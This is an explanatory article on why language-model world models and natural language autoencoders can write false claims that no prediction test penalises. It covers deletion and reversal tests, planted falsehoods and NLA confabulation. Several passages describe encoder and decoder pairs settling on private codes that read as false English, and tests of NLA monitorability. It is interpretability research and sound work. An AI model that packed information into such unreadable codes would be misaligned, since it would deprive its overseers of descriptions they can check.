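# False claims that no prediction tests in natural-language state descriptions

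## State descriptions written in text, and how they are trained

A world model is a program that predicts how its surroundings will change and how an agent's actions affect that change. The idea is decades old. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces one early version to a control system with a separate module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. Most world models since then have stored the current state as long lists of numbers that nobody can read. Some recent ones run on large language models and describe the current state in text. The system predicts what it will observe next from this text, which is called a state description.

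Readable descriptions are appealing because a person can check them. But training rewards the system for its predictions, so it doesn't penalize a false claim that affects none of them. Good predictions may support only part of a description, and how much they support depends on how the system produces the description and what the score measures.

### A world seen in part

Text games are the usual test bed. The game program prints a short description of the player's surroundings, the player types a command such as "open fridge", and the program prints the result. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced a tool that generates many such games, and it explains that one passage rarely gives the player enough information because the player sees only the current room. A player who finds a locked blue chest needs to remember whether a blue key turned up earlier, and the text doesn't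 reveal what a box contains until the player opens it. The same is true of cupboards and fridges in *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a game that simulates primary-school science experiments across ten connected locations.

The hidden state of such a game is all the facts that the program keeps about every object, in view or not. An observation is the text that the program prints on one turn. Because observations show only part of the hidden state, researchers call these settings partially observable. The history is everything that the program has printed and the player has typed so far. A forecast is a prediction of the next observation from the history and the player's next action. A prediction test consists of one or more actions and the observation that the system must forecast.

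One example will serve throughout. A player stands in a kitchen, and the state description contains four claims:

1. The player is in the kitchen.
2. The closed fridge holds an apple.
3. A locked chest, whose key is six moves away, holds a silver coin.
4. A walled-up cellar, which no action reaches, holds a red bicycle.

The first three claims are true. The cellar is in fact empty.

If the player types "look", the program describes the kitchen and its closed fridge but doesn't mention the apple. If the player types "open fridge", the apple appears in the output, and a system that has lost track of it will predict the wrong text. The coin affects the output only if the player first fetches the key. No command reveals whether the bicycle is there.

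In the standard theory of acting under partial observation, an agent summarises its past as a belief state, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example with four squares in a row. The third square, the goal, looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move east or west works nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. If an agent is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares, moves east, and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. An agent that keeps these probabilities can discard its history, because no further detail about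 its past moves and observations would tell it more about where it is. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

Kaelbling and colleagues considered keeping only the most probable state but rejected this as inadequate in general. An agent that is lost should sometimes stop and read a map, and it can only do so sensibly if it takes account of how lost it is. A written description like the one of the kitchen is closer to the option they rejected, because it states that the apple is in the fridge without giving a probability.

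### From history to forecast

A language model can forecast without writing a description. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next passage directly from the whole record of commands and replies. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reproduced the next state exactly in 98.6% of cases on ScienceWorld and 70.6% on TextWorld. On ScienceWorld the model also received a full account of the starting state, which makes the task easier. Nobody can read what such a model has inferred about the closed fridge, because it stays inside the network.

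In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) put a written description between the history and the forecast. One language model performs all three steps of their system, using a different prompt for each.

In the encoding step, the model reads the history and writes a description of the current situation. The description is a list of short facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as "at(P, kitchen)", where P stands for the player, and "in(apple, fridge)". In the transition step, the model takes that description and the player's action and writes a description of the situation after the action. If the action is "open fridge", the fridge changes from closed to open and everything else stays the same. In the decoding step, the model uses the updated description and the action to predict the text the game will print. For most purposes, the last two steps can be treated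 as one. The encoder is then the model that writes the state description from the history, and the decoder is the model that makes predictions from that description.

The most important feature of this design is that once the encoder has written its description, the later steps, including the decoder, have no access to the history. Anything from the past that helps with a forecast therefore has to pass through the description, an arrangement Gao and colleagues call strict mediation. They compare it with a "leaky" design, in which the decoder sees both the description and the full history. The decoder then has more information, but it can ignore the description.

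Other systems use related designs. Agents such as *Agent-BRACE* (2026) and *ABBEL* choose their actions from a written belief. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), the decoder receives only a text summary of what a student knows.

### What accurate forecasts guarantee

Write h for the history, a for the next action, o for the next observation and d for the description. Gao and colleagues call a description sufficient if

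p(o | h, a) = p(o | d, a) for every history h and action a.

The left side is the probability of an observation given the whole history, and the right side is its probability given only the description. If the two are always equal, the description contains everything in the history that helps predict the next observation. This condition is weaker than the one a belief state meets, because it covers only the next observation and does not directly involve the hidden state.

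Their Proposition 1 relates this property to forecast accuracy, which can be measured. Under strict mediation, if the system's forecasts match the true probabilities for every history and every action, then its descriptions are sufficient. When two histories lead the encoder to write the same description, the decoder receives identical input and so makes the same forecast after any given action. If that forecast is correct for both histories, the true probabilities must be the same, and it makes no difference to the next observation which history occurred. In the kitchen, the player might leave an apple in the fridge in one history and take it out again in another. If the encoder writes only "the fridge is closed" in both cases, the decoder makes the same forecast of what the player will see on opening the door, and that forecast must be wrong for at least one of the histories.

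The proof holds for an encoder that always writes the same description for the same history. It can fail for an encoder that draws its descriptions at random, because errors in single descriptions may cancel in the average. Suppose the fridge holds an apple with probability one half after one history and nine tenths after another. The encoder writes "the fridge holds an apple" in half of its draws after the first history and nine tenths after the second, and otherwise writes that the fridge is empty. The decoder treats each description as certain. Its forecasts, averaged over the draws, are exactly right, but a single description doesn't show whether the probability of an apple was one half or nine tenths.

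Proposition 4 of the same paper closes this gap by scoring each drawn description separately. Let ε be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the true probabilities and the forecast from the drawn description. Then the history contains at most ε more information about the next observation than the description does. So a strictly mediated system that forecasts nearly perfectly has nearly sufficient descriptions. In their tests, Gao and colleagues have the model always choose its most likely output, which makes the encoder deterministic, so the simpler argument applies again.

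Proposition 2 deals with the leaky design, where no such guarantee exists. If the encoder always writes the same fixed string, and the decoder ignores it and forecasts from the history, the forecasts can be perfect while the description contains no information about the past. The string could be anything, from a single full stop to a page of detailed falsehoods about the kitchen. This construction fails under strict mediation, because a decoder that sees only the fixed string and an action must make the same forecast after "open fridge" whether or not the apple is there.

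Strict mediation therefore lets forecasts constrain the description, but only the information in it. Proposition 1 shows that a description is sufficient, not that it is true or free of superfluous content. Adding the sentence about the red bicycle to any sufficient description of the kitchen gives a longer text that still separates every pair of histories the shorter one separated. A decoder can still make every correct forecast from it, and the proof still holds. The same is true if the added sentence states that the cellar is empty, whether or not it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction problem may have several sufficient descriptions and that they do not require the smallest.

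Looking further ahead brings in some of what a one-step definition leaves out. A follow-up by an overlapping group, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, states the condition for k actions in a row:

p(o₁, …, oₖ | h, a₁, …, aₖ) = p(o₁, …, oₖ | d, a₁, …, aₖ).

No single command reveals the silver coin, so a description that omits it can pass every one-step test. Once the tests are long enough for the player to fetch the key and open the chest, a system that has lost the coin will fail. The tests cannot detect the bicycle for any k. Wang and colleagues explicitly do not require a description to recover the hidden state. It has to preserve only those differences between histories that show up in later observations, so a description that falsely puts a bicycle in the cellar still meets this standard.

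### How the descriptions are trained

The propositions assume perfect forecasts, which training has to approximate as closely as possible. Gao and colleagues use the games' hidden states only for the final evaluation, so the encoder is not trained to imitate correct descriptions. They reasonably argue that no record of the hidden state exists outside a game. Their training data contain only what a player would have seen and typed.

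Training uses reinforcement learning, which has the model try several outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each recorded history, the encoder writes four candidate descriptions. Each of these leads to four candidate descriptions of the situation after the action, and each of those leads to four forecasts, for a total of 64. The program extracts the facts from each forecast and scores them against the facts in the passage the game printed. An updated description receives the average score of its four forecasts, and an original description receives the average score of the four updated descriptions that came from it. Training then reinforces the candidates that score higher than the others in their group of four.

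A description's main reward therefore depends entirely on the forecasts made from it. If two sibling descriptions of the kitchen differ only in that one includes the bicycle, they will earn the same main reward unless the extra line happens to make the decoder's forecasts worse. The prompt tells the encoder to include only facts it has seen or can confidently infer, and not to guess. That probably keeps out some invented details, but no part of the reward checks the description against the game's hidden state.

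Gao and colleagues add some smaller rewards. One of them, the support reward, checks whether the facts in the forecast also appear in the updated description, so that the decoder does not make up passages with no basis in the text. Adding it improved long forecasts. With a four-billion-parameter model on TextWorld, the observation score nine steps ahead rose from 0.345 to 0.541. But the support reward does not penalize a description for containing facts that the forecast does not mention. The paper defends this as deliberate, since the system may need those facts later. The apple in the closed fridge is one such fact, but the bicycle also goes unpenalized. Two other small rewards favor compact descriptions.

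The proposition refers to "every action", but each history in the recorded games comes with only the one action that the player took next. Gao and colleagues got a wide spread of actions by generating games with a mixture of expert, random and deliberately failing players (2,726 play-throughs for TextWorld and 600 for ScienceWorld). Even so, if players rarely open a particular cupboard, what the encoder writes about its contents hardly affects the average score.

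### What the comparison measured

Gao and colleagues tested four designs on games they had held back from training. One forecasts directly from the history. Another is strict but passes lists of numbers to the decoder instead of text. The other two write text descriptions, one leaky and one strict. The observation score compares the facts in the forecast with those in the real passage. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of stated facts that are correct with the share of required facts that are stated, and it equals 1 only if both shares are 100%. The state score applies the same formula to the description.

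The figures below are for Qwen3-32B, the largest model used, on the hardest cases. Difficulty is the number of facts the game needs to print the next passage, and the hardest cases need at least four in TextWorld and at least thirty in ScienceWorld.

| Design | TextWorld, observation score | TextWorld, state score | ScienceWorld, observation score | ScienceWorld, state score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
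| History only | 0.655 | – | 0.565 | – |
| Strict, numbers | 0.547 | – | 0.487 | – |
| Leaky, text | 0.693 | 0.425 | 0.561 | 0.415 |
| Strict, text | 0.706 | 0.531 | 0.775 | 0.624 |

On TextWorld, the strict and leaky designs forecast about equally well, and the difference of 0.013 is within the statistical noise. But the strict design's descriptions scored 0.531, against 0.425 for the leaky design's. Someone who looked only at the forecasts could not tell which system had the better descriptions, which is the possibility described in Proposition 2. The proposition also allows the leaky system's descriptions to be empty, but they were far from it, so the freedom to ignore the description seems to make it worse without emptying it. On ScienceWorld, the strict design had both better descriptions and much better forecasts.

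The strict version's advantage also grows when the system runs forward on its own predictions. Nine steps ahead on ScienceWorld, the strict version had a state score of 0.501, compared with 0.263 for the leaky version of the same model. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, in which the leaky decoder learned to rely on a true history but after a few steps has only its own predictions.

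For the state score, Gao and colleagues compare the description only with the facts that the game needs to print the next passage. These include the player's location, the visible objects and their condition, and the exits. The contents of a container count only if it is open after the player's action. A state score of 0.531 therefore does not mean that about half of the description is true.

Suppose the player types "look" and the game needs four facts to print the kitchen. A description with exactly those four facts scores 1. Adding the claim that the closed fridge holds an apple lowers the score to 0.89, because only four of the five claims now match. Adding the claim about the bicycle instead lowers it by the same amount, even though the apple claim is true and will matter once someone opens the fridge, while the bicycle claim is false and will never matter. After a narrower command,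 such as picking something up, the target includes only the facts that the reply reflects, so even correct statements about the rest of the room can count as errors. The strict system's higher state score therefore shows that its descriptions better match the facts needed for the next prediction, but not how many of the remaining claims are false and how many are true but not needed at that moment.

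In the example the paper prints, the player has just left a bathroom for a corridor and types "look". The leaky system's description still has the player in the bathroom, and the system forecasts the bathroom. The strict system's description places the player in the corridor with the kitchen to the north. That system correctly forecasts a corridor with an exit to the north, but it misses two other exits and adds a light bulb. Its description also lists "fried(cookbook)" as a fact, although the printed history doesn't mention anyone frying a cookbook. Gao and colleagues do not report what the system would have forecast without that line.

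## What makes a claim predictively inert, and how experiments detect it

Anyone with access to the system could test whether the line about the fried cookbook affected its forecast by deleting the line, rerunning the decoder on the same command and comparing the two forecasts. If the forecasts match, the line is inert for that command. It might still matter for another command, such as "examine cookbook", or for a decoder with different training. A definition of inertness therefore has to specify the description containing the claim, the decoder and the set of prediction tests.

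### The definition

Write d for the description, c for one claim in it and T for the set of tests. The decoder gives a probability q(o | d, a) to each observation o after the actions a, which may be one action or several in a row. Let d − c be the description without the claim, and d[not c] the description with the claim reversed, so that "the closed fridge holds an apple" becomes "the closed fridge does not hold an apple". The claim is predictively inert if

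q(o | d, a) = q(o | d − c, a) = q(o | d[not c], a) for every observation o and for the actions a of every test in T.

A claim is active if deleting or reversing it changes at least one of these forecasts.

Language models rarely satisfy the equation exactly, because almost any change to the input shifts the output probabilities a little. Experimenters therefore set a threshold and ignore smaller changes. They also tend to measure the score instead of the forecast itself. If S(d) is the average score of the forecasts from d, a deletion test computes

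Δ(c) = S(d) − S(d − c),

which is how far the score falls when the claim is gone. An inert claim has a Δ of zero, but a Δ of zero doesn't prove that a claim is inert. The forecast may have changed in a part that the score ignores, or from one wrong answer to another that is equally wrong.

Deleting a claim and reversing it can give different results. Suppose that nine in ten fridges in the training games hold an apple. With the claim in place, the decoder assigns probability 1 to "open fridge" revealing an apple. Deleting the claim lowers the probability only to 0.9, because the decoder has learned what fridges usually contain. Reversing the claim lowers it to 0. If the decoder prints only its most likely output, deleting the claim doesn't change what it prints, so the claim looks inert even though reversing it would change the output.

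For a decoder that handles missing information by averaging over the possibilities, the two effects have a simple relation. Let π be the probability that the decoder gives to c when it has only the rest of the description. Then

q(o | d, a) − q(o | d − c, a) = (1 − π) × [q(o | d, a) − q(o | d[not c], a)].

The effect of deletion equals the effect of reversal multiplied by 1 − π, so the deletion test is least sensitive to claims that the decoder would have guessed anyway. Real language models need not average in this way, and deleting a claim can change their forecasts more than reversing it does. For example, a decoder might have learned that games with a cellar print longer room descriptions. Deleting the sentence about the cellar and its bicycle would then change the forecast for "look", but changing "holds a red bicycle" to "holds no red bicycle" would not, because the text would still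 mention the cellar.

So far this concerns only the decoder's use of a claim. It is a separate matter whether the claim's truth makes any difference to what the player will observe. It makes none if

p(o | h, a, c) = p(o | h, a, not c) for every sequence of actions a,

where p is the game's true probability once the hidden fact is fixed one way or the other. This holds for the bicycle but not for the apple.

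A poorly trained decoder may still ignore the apple claim and always forecast an empty fridge. The claim is then inert even though its truth matters, and better training would make it active. Conversely, an encoder and decoder trained together could settle on a code in which "red bicycle" means that the oven is hot and "blue bicycle" means that it is cold. The sentence about the bicycle would then be active, although nothing in the cellar affects any observation. But no test rewards a decoder for using that sentence's literal meaning.

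### True or false, active or inert

A claim can be true or false and, independently, active or inert, so there are four combinations. The table gives an example of each, assuming that the player is in the kitchen, the decoder takes claims literally, and each test uses a single command. An encoder might mention the pear if it had lost track of the apple.

| | Active | Inert |
|---|---|---|
| True | The closed fridge holds an apple. | A locked chest, whose key is six moves away, holds a silver coin. |
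| False | The closed fridge holds a pear. | A walled-up cellar holds a red bicycle. |

The score penalizes the claim about the pear once a test includes "open fridge". The claims about the coin and the bicycle get the same score, though one is true and the other is false.

A false claim can also affect a prediction without making it wrong. Suppose the player has three coins in a purse and two in a pocket, but the encoder writes four and one. If the only relevant command prints the total, the forecast of five coins is correct. Deleting either claim spoils the forecast, so a deletion test would mark both as useful even though both are false.

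### Claims that change status

Some claims are inert only because another claim gives the same information. Suppose the encoder writes both that the fridge holds an apple and that there is an apple in the fridge. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, but deleting both changes the forecast for "open fridge". A researcher who tested each claim separately and then removed all the apparently inert ones at once would remove both sentences. Removing one claim at a time and retesting the rest after each removal is safer.

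Unlike deletion, reversing one copy of a duplicated claim makes the description contradict itself, which may well change the decoder's forecast. That copy would then count as active, because the definition requires both deletion and reversal to leave the forecasts unchanged. A claim can also duplicate others without repeating their words. If it follows from two other claims, deleting it alone removes no information.

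Other claims matter only in combination. Suppose a description includes two claims, that a green key fits a certain box and that the player is carrying the key. With both claims present, the decoder gives "unlock box" a 0.95 chance of success. With only one or neither, it gives 0.05. Deleting either claim, or both, lowers the probability by 0.90, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. If the encoder had written only that the key fits, that claim would have been inert, because the decoder would give 0.05 with or without it.

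The claim about the silver coin is inert in short tests and active in tests long enough for the player to open the chest. If the description and decoder stay fixed, adding tests can make an inert claim active, but an active claim stays active.

### A planted falsehood in a business simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of false claims by planting them in a world model's descriptions. They used CEO-Bench, a simulation of an invented company in which each step is one week. The player sets the price, the capacity and the spending on operations and development, and the program then reports the company's figures.

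The score covers four of those figures: cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats (places on business subscriptions) and open issues. Each error is divided by the true value, or by 100 if the true value is smaller, and capped at 1. The score is one minus the average of the four errors, multiplied by 100. A wrong cash forecast can therefore lower the score by at most 25 points, however large the error, if the other three figures stay the same.

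After the encoder wrote its description of a company, the researchers inserted a false claim and compared the forecasts with and without it, keeping the company's future actions the same. In one condition, the claim was that an outside cause was draining $5,000 in cash every week. In the other, it was about latency, the delay before the company's service responds. The test covered 67 companies, with one target week for each and forecasts from one to ten weeks ahead. It is a deletion test in reverse, since removing the inserted claim restores the encoder's own description.

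The recursive system updates the description one week at a time and feeds each updated version into the next step. The structured system reads the original description and lists the changes for all the weeks in a single pass. Before reinforcement learning, the structured system had learned only from examples that a larger model wrote.

| System | Average score without a planted claim | Points lost to the cash claim | Points lost to the latency claim |
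|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 80.0 | 11.1 | −0.1 |
| Structured, before reinforcement learning | 83.2 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Structured, fully trained | 87.1 | 1.7 | −0.1 |

The false cash claim was active in all three systems, but the size of its effect varied widely. In the recursive system, it lowered the score by 8.0 to 13.6 points at every distance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the claim persists there because each step passes it on to the next, but they add that the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. In the fully trained system, the drop shrank from 3.0 points one week ahead to 0.1 points ten weeks ahead. A drop of 0.1 is well within the noise, since the latency claim moved the score by up to 1.4 points in either direction at individual distances.

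Wang and colleagues present this as robustness, which is accurate if the aim is to forecast well. It is a drawback for someone who wants to read the description. The fully trained system forecasts best, but its score for forecasts ten weeks ahead is almost no help in detecting a false statement about one of the four subjects the score covers.

The recursive system's loss is oddly large. A company in a separate experiment in the same paper starts with $811,000 in cash. For a company of that size, subtracting $5,000 a week would put the cash forecast off by about 0.6% after one week and 6% after ten, lowering the score by 0.15 and 1.5 points. The recursive system lost 8.0 and 12.0 points. Either the tested companies had much less cash, or the claim affected the forecasts in ways beyond its literal content. In the second case, Δ in any deletion test would measure how much a sentence disturbs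 the decoder as well as how much information it contains.

The latency claim also differs from the bicycle because CEO-Bench reports latency to the player every week, though the score leaves it out. The near-zero averages therefore show only that the claim was inert for the score. The decoder may well have changed its latency forecast, and a score that included latency could have revealed that the claim was false.

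### How natural language autoencoders work

Wang and colleagues chose the planted claims themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how many of the claims an encoder writes unprompted are inert. Researchers have tested such claims one at a time in a related kind of system, the natural language autoencoder (NLA).

When a language model reads a text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe a way to put an activation into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short passages about it, called an explanation. The reconstructor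 receives only the explanation and produces a new list of numbers, which should match the original activation as closely as possible.

The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the activation to its reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the activation to the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to favour explanations that lead to close reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from those explanations. The NLAs for the Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

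An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input text, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training. They point out that the objective does not require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that NLAs with different starting texts can reach similar scores while their explanations differ in plausibility.

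In an NLA, the verbalizer corresponds to the encoder of a world model and the reconstructor to the decoder. The design is strictly mediated because the reconstructor never receives the activation. But an NLA reconstructs an activation that already exists, with no actions or later observations, so it does not forecast anything. A claim in an NLA is inert if deleting or reversing it leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Experiments on NLAs can show how a decoder trained together with its encoder responds to false claims, but not how those claims would affect a forecast.

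Researchers can check an explanation's claims about the text the model was reading by comparing them with that text, but they have no such record for claims about what the model was thinking.

### What happens when claims are deleted

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on passages of ordinary text, including one about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the claims that the passage could confirm or refute and classified each by whether it was true and how specific it was. It was generally reliable but sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

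About 64% of claims about themes, such as the claim that the text concerned the records of the Joseon dynasty, were true. This compares with 28% of claims about entities, such as a named king, and 24% of claims about details, such as an alleged quotation. Most of the false claims were still somewhat related to the passage. For example, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of that dynasty, which the passage did not mention.

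The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting one related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. A related falsehood probably helps because it contains some truth. For example, the passage does not mention the name of the annals, but the name correctly indicates that the subject is Korean history. Deleting the name removes both the error and the hint, so Δ measures only their combined effect.

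Both trends were noisy in individual transcripts, and Fraser-Taliante and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. In a hypothetical example, a deletion test flags true claims as important twice as often as false ones, and a claim about an entity starts with a 28% chance of being true. If the test flags the claim, that chance rises to about 44%, so the claim is still more likely to be false.

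The researchers also ran the NLA separately on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the last one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This check needs no deletion, but it too works only on average, and an error that the verbalizer makes consistently would also recur. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

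Two studies found that further training did not reduce the share of false claims, even though true claims help reconstruction more on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose when they trained NLAs for three open models. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, Lek and colleagues judged between 76% and 93% of claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the text. The two groups used different models and judges, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But both results suggest that the average advantage of true claims in a deletion test is too weak for training to remove false ones. Lek and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours any text that helps recover the activation, even if the passage doesn't support it.

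### What happens when claims are reversed

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used reversal on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. An editing model changed one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative, and the test measured how far the reconstruction score fell. A score of 0 corresponds to a match with an unrelated activation, and 1 is perfect. The original explanations averaged 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when reversed, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

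Dingeto treats these shares as lower bounds because the test often misses information that the activation contains. In a control experiment, it detected a known topic only 28% of the time. Even so, the score depended much more on the general subject than on most individual details. Paraphrasing the explanation kept 89% of the score, while masking the content words kept only 4%.

The results also depend on careful editing. When one editing model also rewrote the words around a claim, the share of claims that appeared to matter rose about sevenfold. Dingeto therefore used a different editor, which made valid edits 99.3% of the time, and discarded the invalid edits.

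He also compared reversal with a simpler method that replaces a claim's words with neutral filler, which is close to deletion. The two methods almost always agreed on which claims mattered (0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So although deletion and reversal can disagree in principle, they rarely did in this NLA. By contrast, the LessWrong post *some observations about nla explanations* reports that, in an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 12B, replacing paragraphs with ones from a random explanation did consistently more damage than deleting them. This replacement both removes information and adds misleading information.

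*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared explanations in pairs. The reconstructor turned both texts into activations, and the text whose result was closer to the real activation won. The NLA's own explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. Against a version of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time in 35 trials. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this is compatible with chance. The experiment also assumes that the NLA's own explanation is true, which is generous given the error rates above. If the original already had the detail wrong, the trial compared two false versions of the claim.

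False claims that hardly matter individually can still matter as a group. The LessWrong post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B in which about 90% of names, numbers and quotations had no support in the text. Swapping all of them at once for others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219, from about 0.41. Rewriting the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072.

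This result seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that only about one specific claim in fifty matters. The models differ, but redundancy could explain much of the gap. For example, an explanation may mention both Bing Maps and the city of Redmond, each of which points to Microsoft. If one is removed, the reconstructor can still get the right subject from the other. In the post's example, an edit changed Bing Maps to Stripe and Redmond to Austin, removing both hints. Such a swap also changes the apparent subject of the text, and that change, rather than the names themselves, may explain part of the drop in FVE.

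### What a deletion test shows about truth

A large Δ shows that the decoder uses a claim's wording, but not that it uses the wording for its ordinary meaning, as Dingeto demonstrated with invented stories whose facts he knew exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA received an activation from before the story mentioned the juggling or the bead. Its explanation scored 0.94 and contained five specific claims.

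| Claim in the explanation | Fact in the story | True? | Drop in score when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at a market | A forest | No | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | A compass | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | She juggles | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | A bead | No | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the only true claim counts as inert and three of the four false ones count as active. The claim about painting has the largest effect, although the story had not yet mentioned that activity, so the activation could not contain it. Dingeto describes such wording as a private code, like the bicycle whose colour stands for the temperature of the oven. All five standard training runs on invented stories produced codes of this kind. When he trained the underlying story model to keep the name, place and object easy to read from its activations,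 the NLA stated all three correctly, and reversing any one had an effect of about 0.33.

Repeating a deletion test with an independent decoder can distinguish a claim that works through its ordinary meaning from one that works only as a private code between two models. Dingeto trained a second decoder that had never seen the first pair's explanations. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims affected the score with the original decoder, but only between 8% and 23% did with the new one. True claims kept their effect.

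Even then, a false claim can pass the test. The name of the Korean annals would help any reader who knows some history, and the miscounted coins would give the right total to any decoder that can add. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, likewise argue that an NLA's explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

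A small Δ is no better as evidence of falsehood, because the claim may repeat another one, the decoder may have guessed it anyway, or the claim may be true of something the tests do not reach, like the coin in the chest. A deletion test gives useful evidence when a false claim makes a forecast worse. If deleting the claim about the pear improves the forecast for "open fridge", and an independent decoder improves in the same way, there is good reason to suspect that the fridge holds no pear. Deleting the claim about the bicycle in the cellar leaves the score unchanged whether or not the claim is true, so the test cannot show whether the bicycle is there.

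## Why many descriptions give the same predictions

Deleting or reversing the claim about the bicycle doesn't change any forecast, so at least three descriptions of the kitchen earn the same score: one with a red bicycle in the cellar, one with no red bicycle there, and one with no mention of it. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning the evidence doesn't settle which of several rival accounts is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends exactly $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

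### The argument and the count

For state descriptions, the underdetermination argument has three premises:

1. Some claims are predictively inert, so anyone can add, delete or reverse them without changing a forecast in the stated tests.
2. The score depends only on the forecasts, so all the resulting descriptions earn the same score.
3. A description contradicts the version of itself with one claim reversed, so the two cannot both be true.

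If all three hold, the score cannot single out the true description.

The reversal tests on the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B showed that claims that hardly affect a score are easy to find. The second premise is true of an observation score or an FVE, but training may include other rewards. Gao and colleagues, for example, penalize redundant and unnecessary facts, which discourages any mention of the cellar. But "the cellar holds a red bicycle" and "the cellar holds no red bicycle" are almost the same length, so once the encoder has mentioned the cellar, the penalty does not favor the true sentence. The third premise is a matter of logic if the sentences have their ordinary meanings, though some philosophers deny that descriptions with the same predictions really contradict each other.

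The number of equally good descriptions grows quickly with the number of untested claims. Suppose the house has ten sealed rooms instead of one walled-up cellar, and the encoder states for each room whether it holds a bicycle. Each answer can be yes or no, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions get the same score. Only one is entirely true, only 56 are right about eight or more rooms, and 252 are wrong about exactly five. If the encoder may also leave rooms out, each room has three options, and the number of descriptions rises to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Of these, 1,024 contain nothing false, but only one of those covers all ten rooms.

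This count assumes that every combination of answers is logically possible and that the forecasts stay the same however many answers change at once. Testing claims one at a time doesn't establish the second condition. For example, if three sentences state that the oven is hot and the decoder follows the majority, reversing any one of them leaves the forecast unchanged, but reversing two changes it. The sealed rooms meet both conditions if the decoder ignores everything written about them.

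The count shows how many descriptions get the same score, but it doesn't show how likely the encoder is to write each one. An encoder with a 90% chance of being right about each room, independently of the others, would write the wholly true description about 35% of the time. But it could not have learned that accuracy from the score, so the accuracy would have to come from elsewhere, such as what the language model had already learned about houses.

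### False sentences that work as a code

Some falsehoods survive because they are inert, meaning the decoder ignores them, and others survive because the decoder has learned to read them as a private code. Suppose the encoder always writes the opposite of the truth about the fridge, writing "the fridge is empty" whenever it holds an apple. A decoder trained with this encoder will learn to forecast an apple when it reads that the fridge is empty, and its forecasts can be perfect. This false claim is active because the decoder uses it, so correcting it would make the forecast wrong.

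Each yes-or-no fact that affects the forecasts doubles the number of possible codes, just as each inert claim doubles the number of possible descriptions. The encoder can state each fact correctly or in reverse, so ten facts give 1,024 codes. Every code can support perfect forecasts, but only one states every fact correctly. Each code needs a decoder that has learned to read it, whereas a single decoder gives the same forecasts from all 1,024 descriptions of the sealed rooms. Both models normally start out able to read ordinary English, so the literal reading is the easiest to learn. If they started from false text instead, training might correct the text or might teach the models to use it.

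### An NLA that started from false text

In 2026, researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried this with an NLA. They used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the example explanations, written by Claude, used at the start of training. For the normal NLA, Claude read a snippet of text and described the two or three features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. For the other, the researchers prompted Claude to identify those features and then write related but entirely false nonsense. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning.

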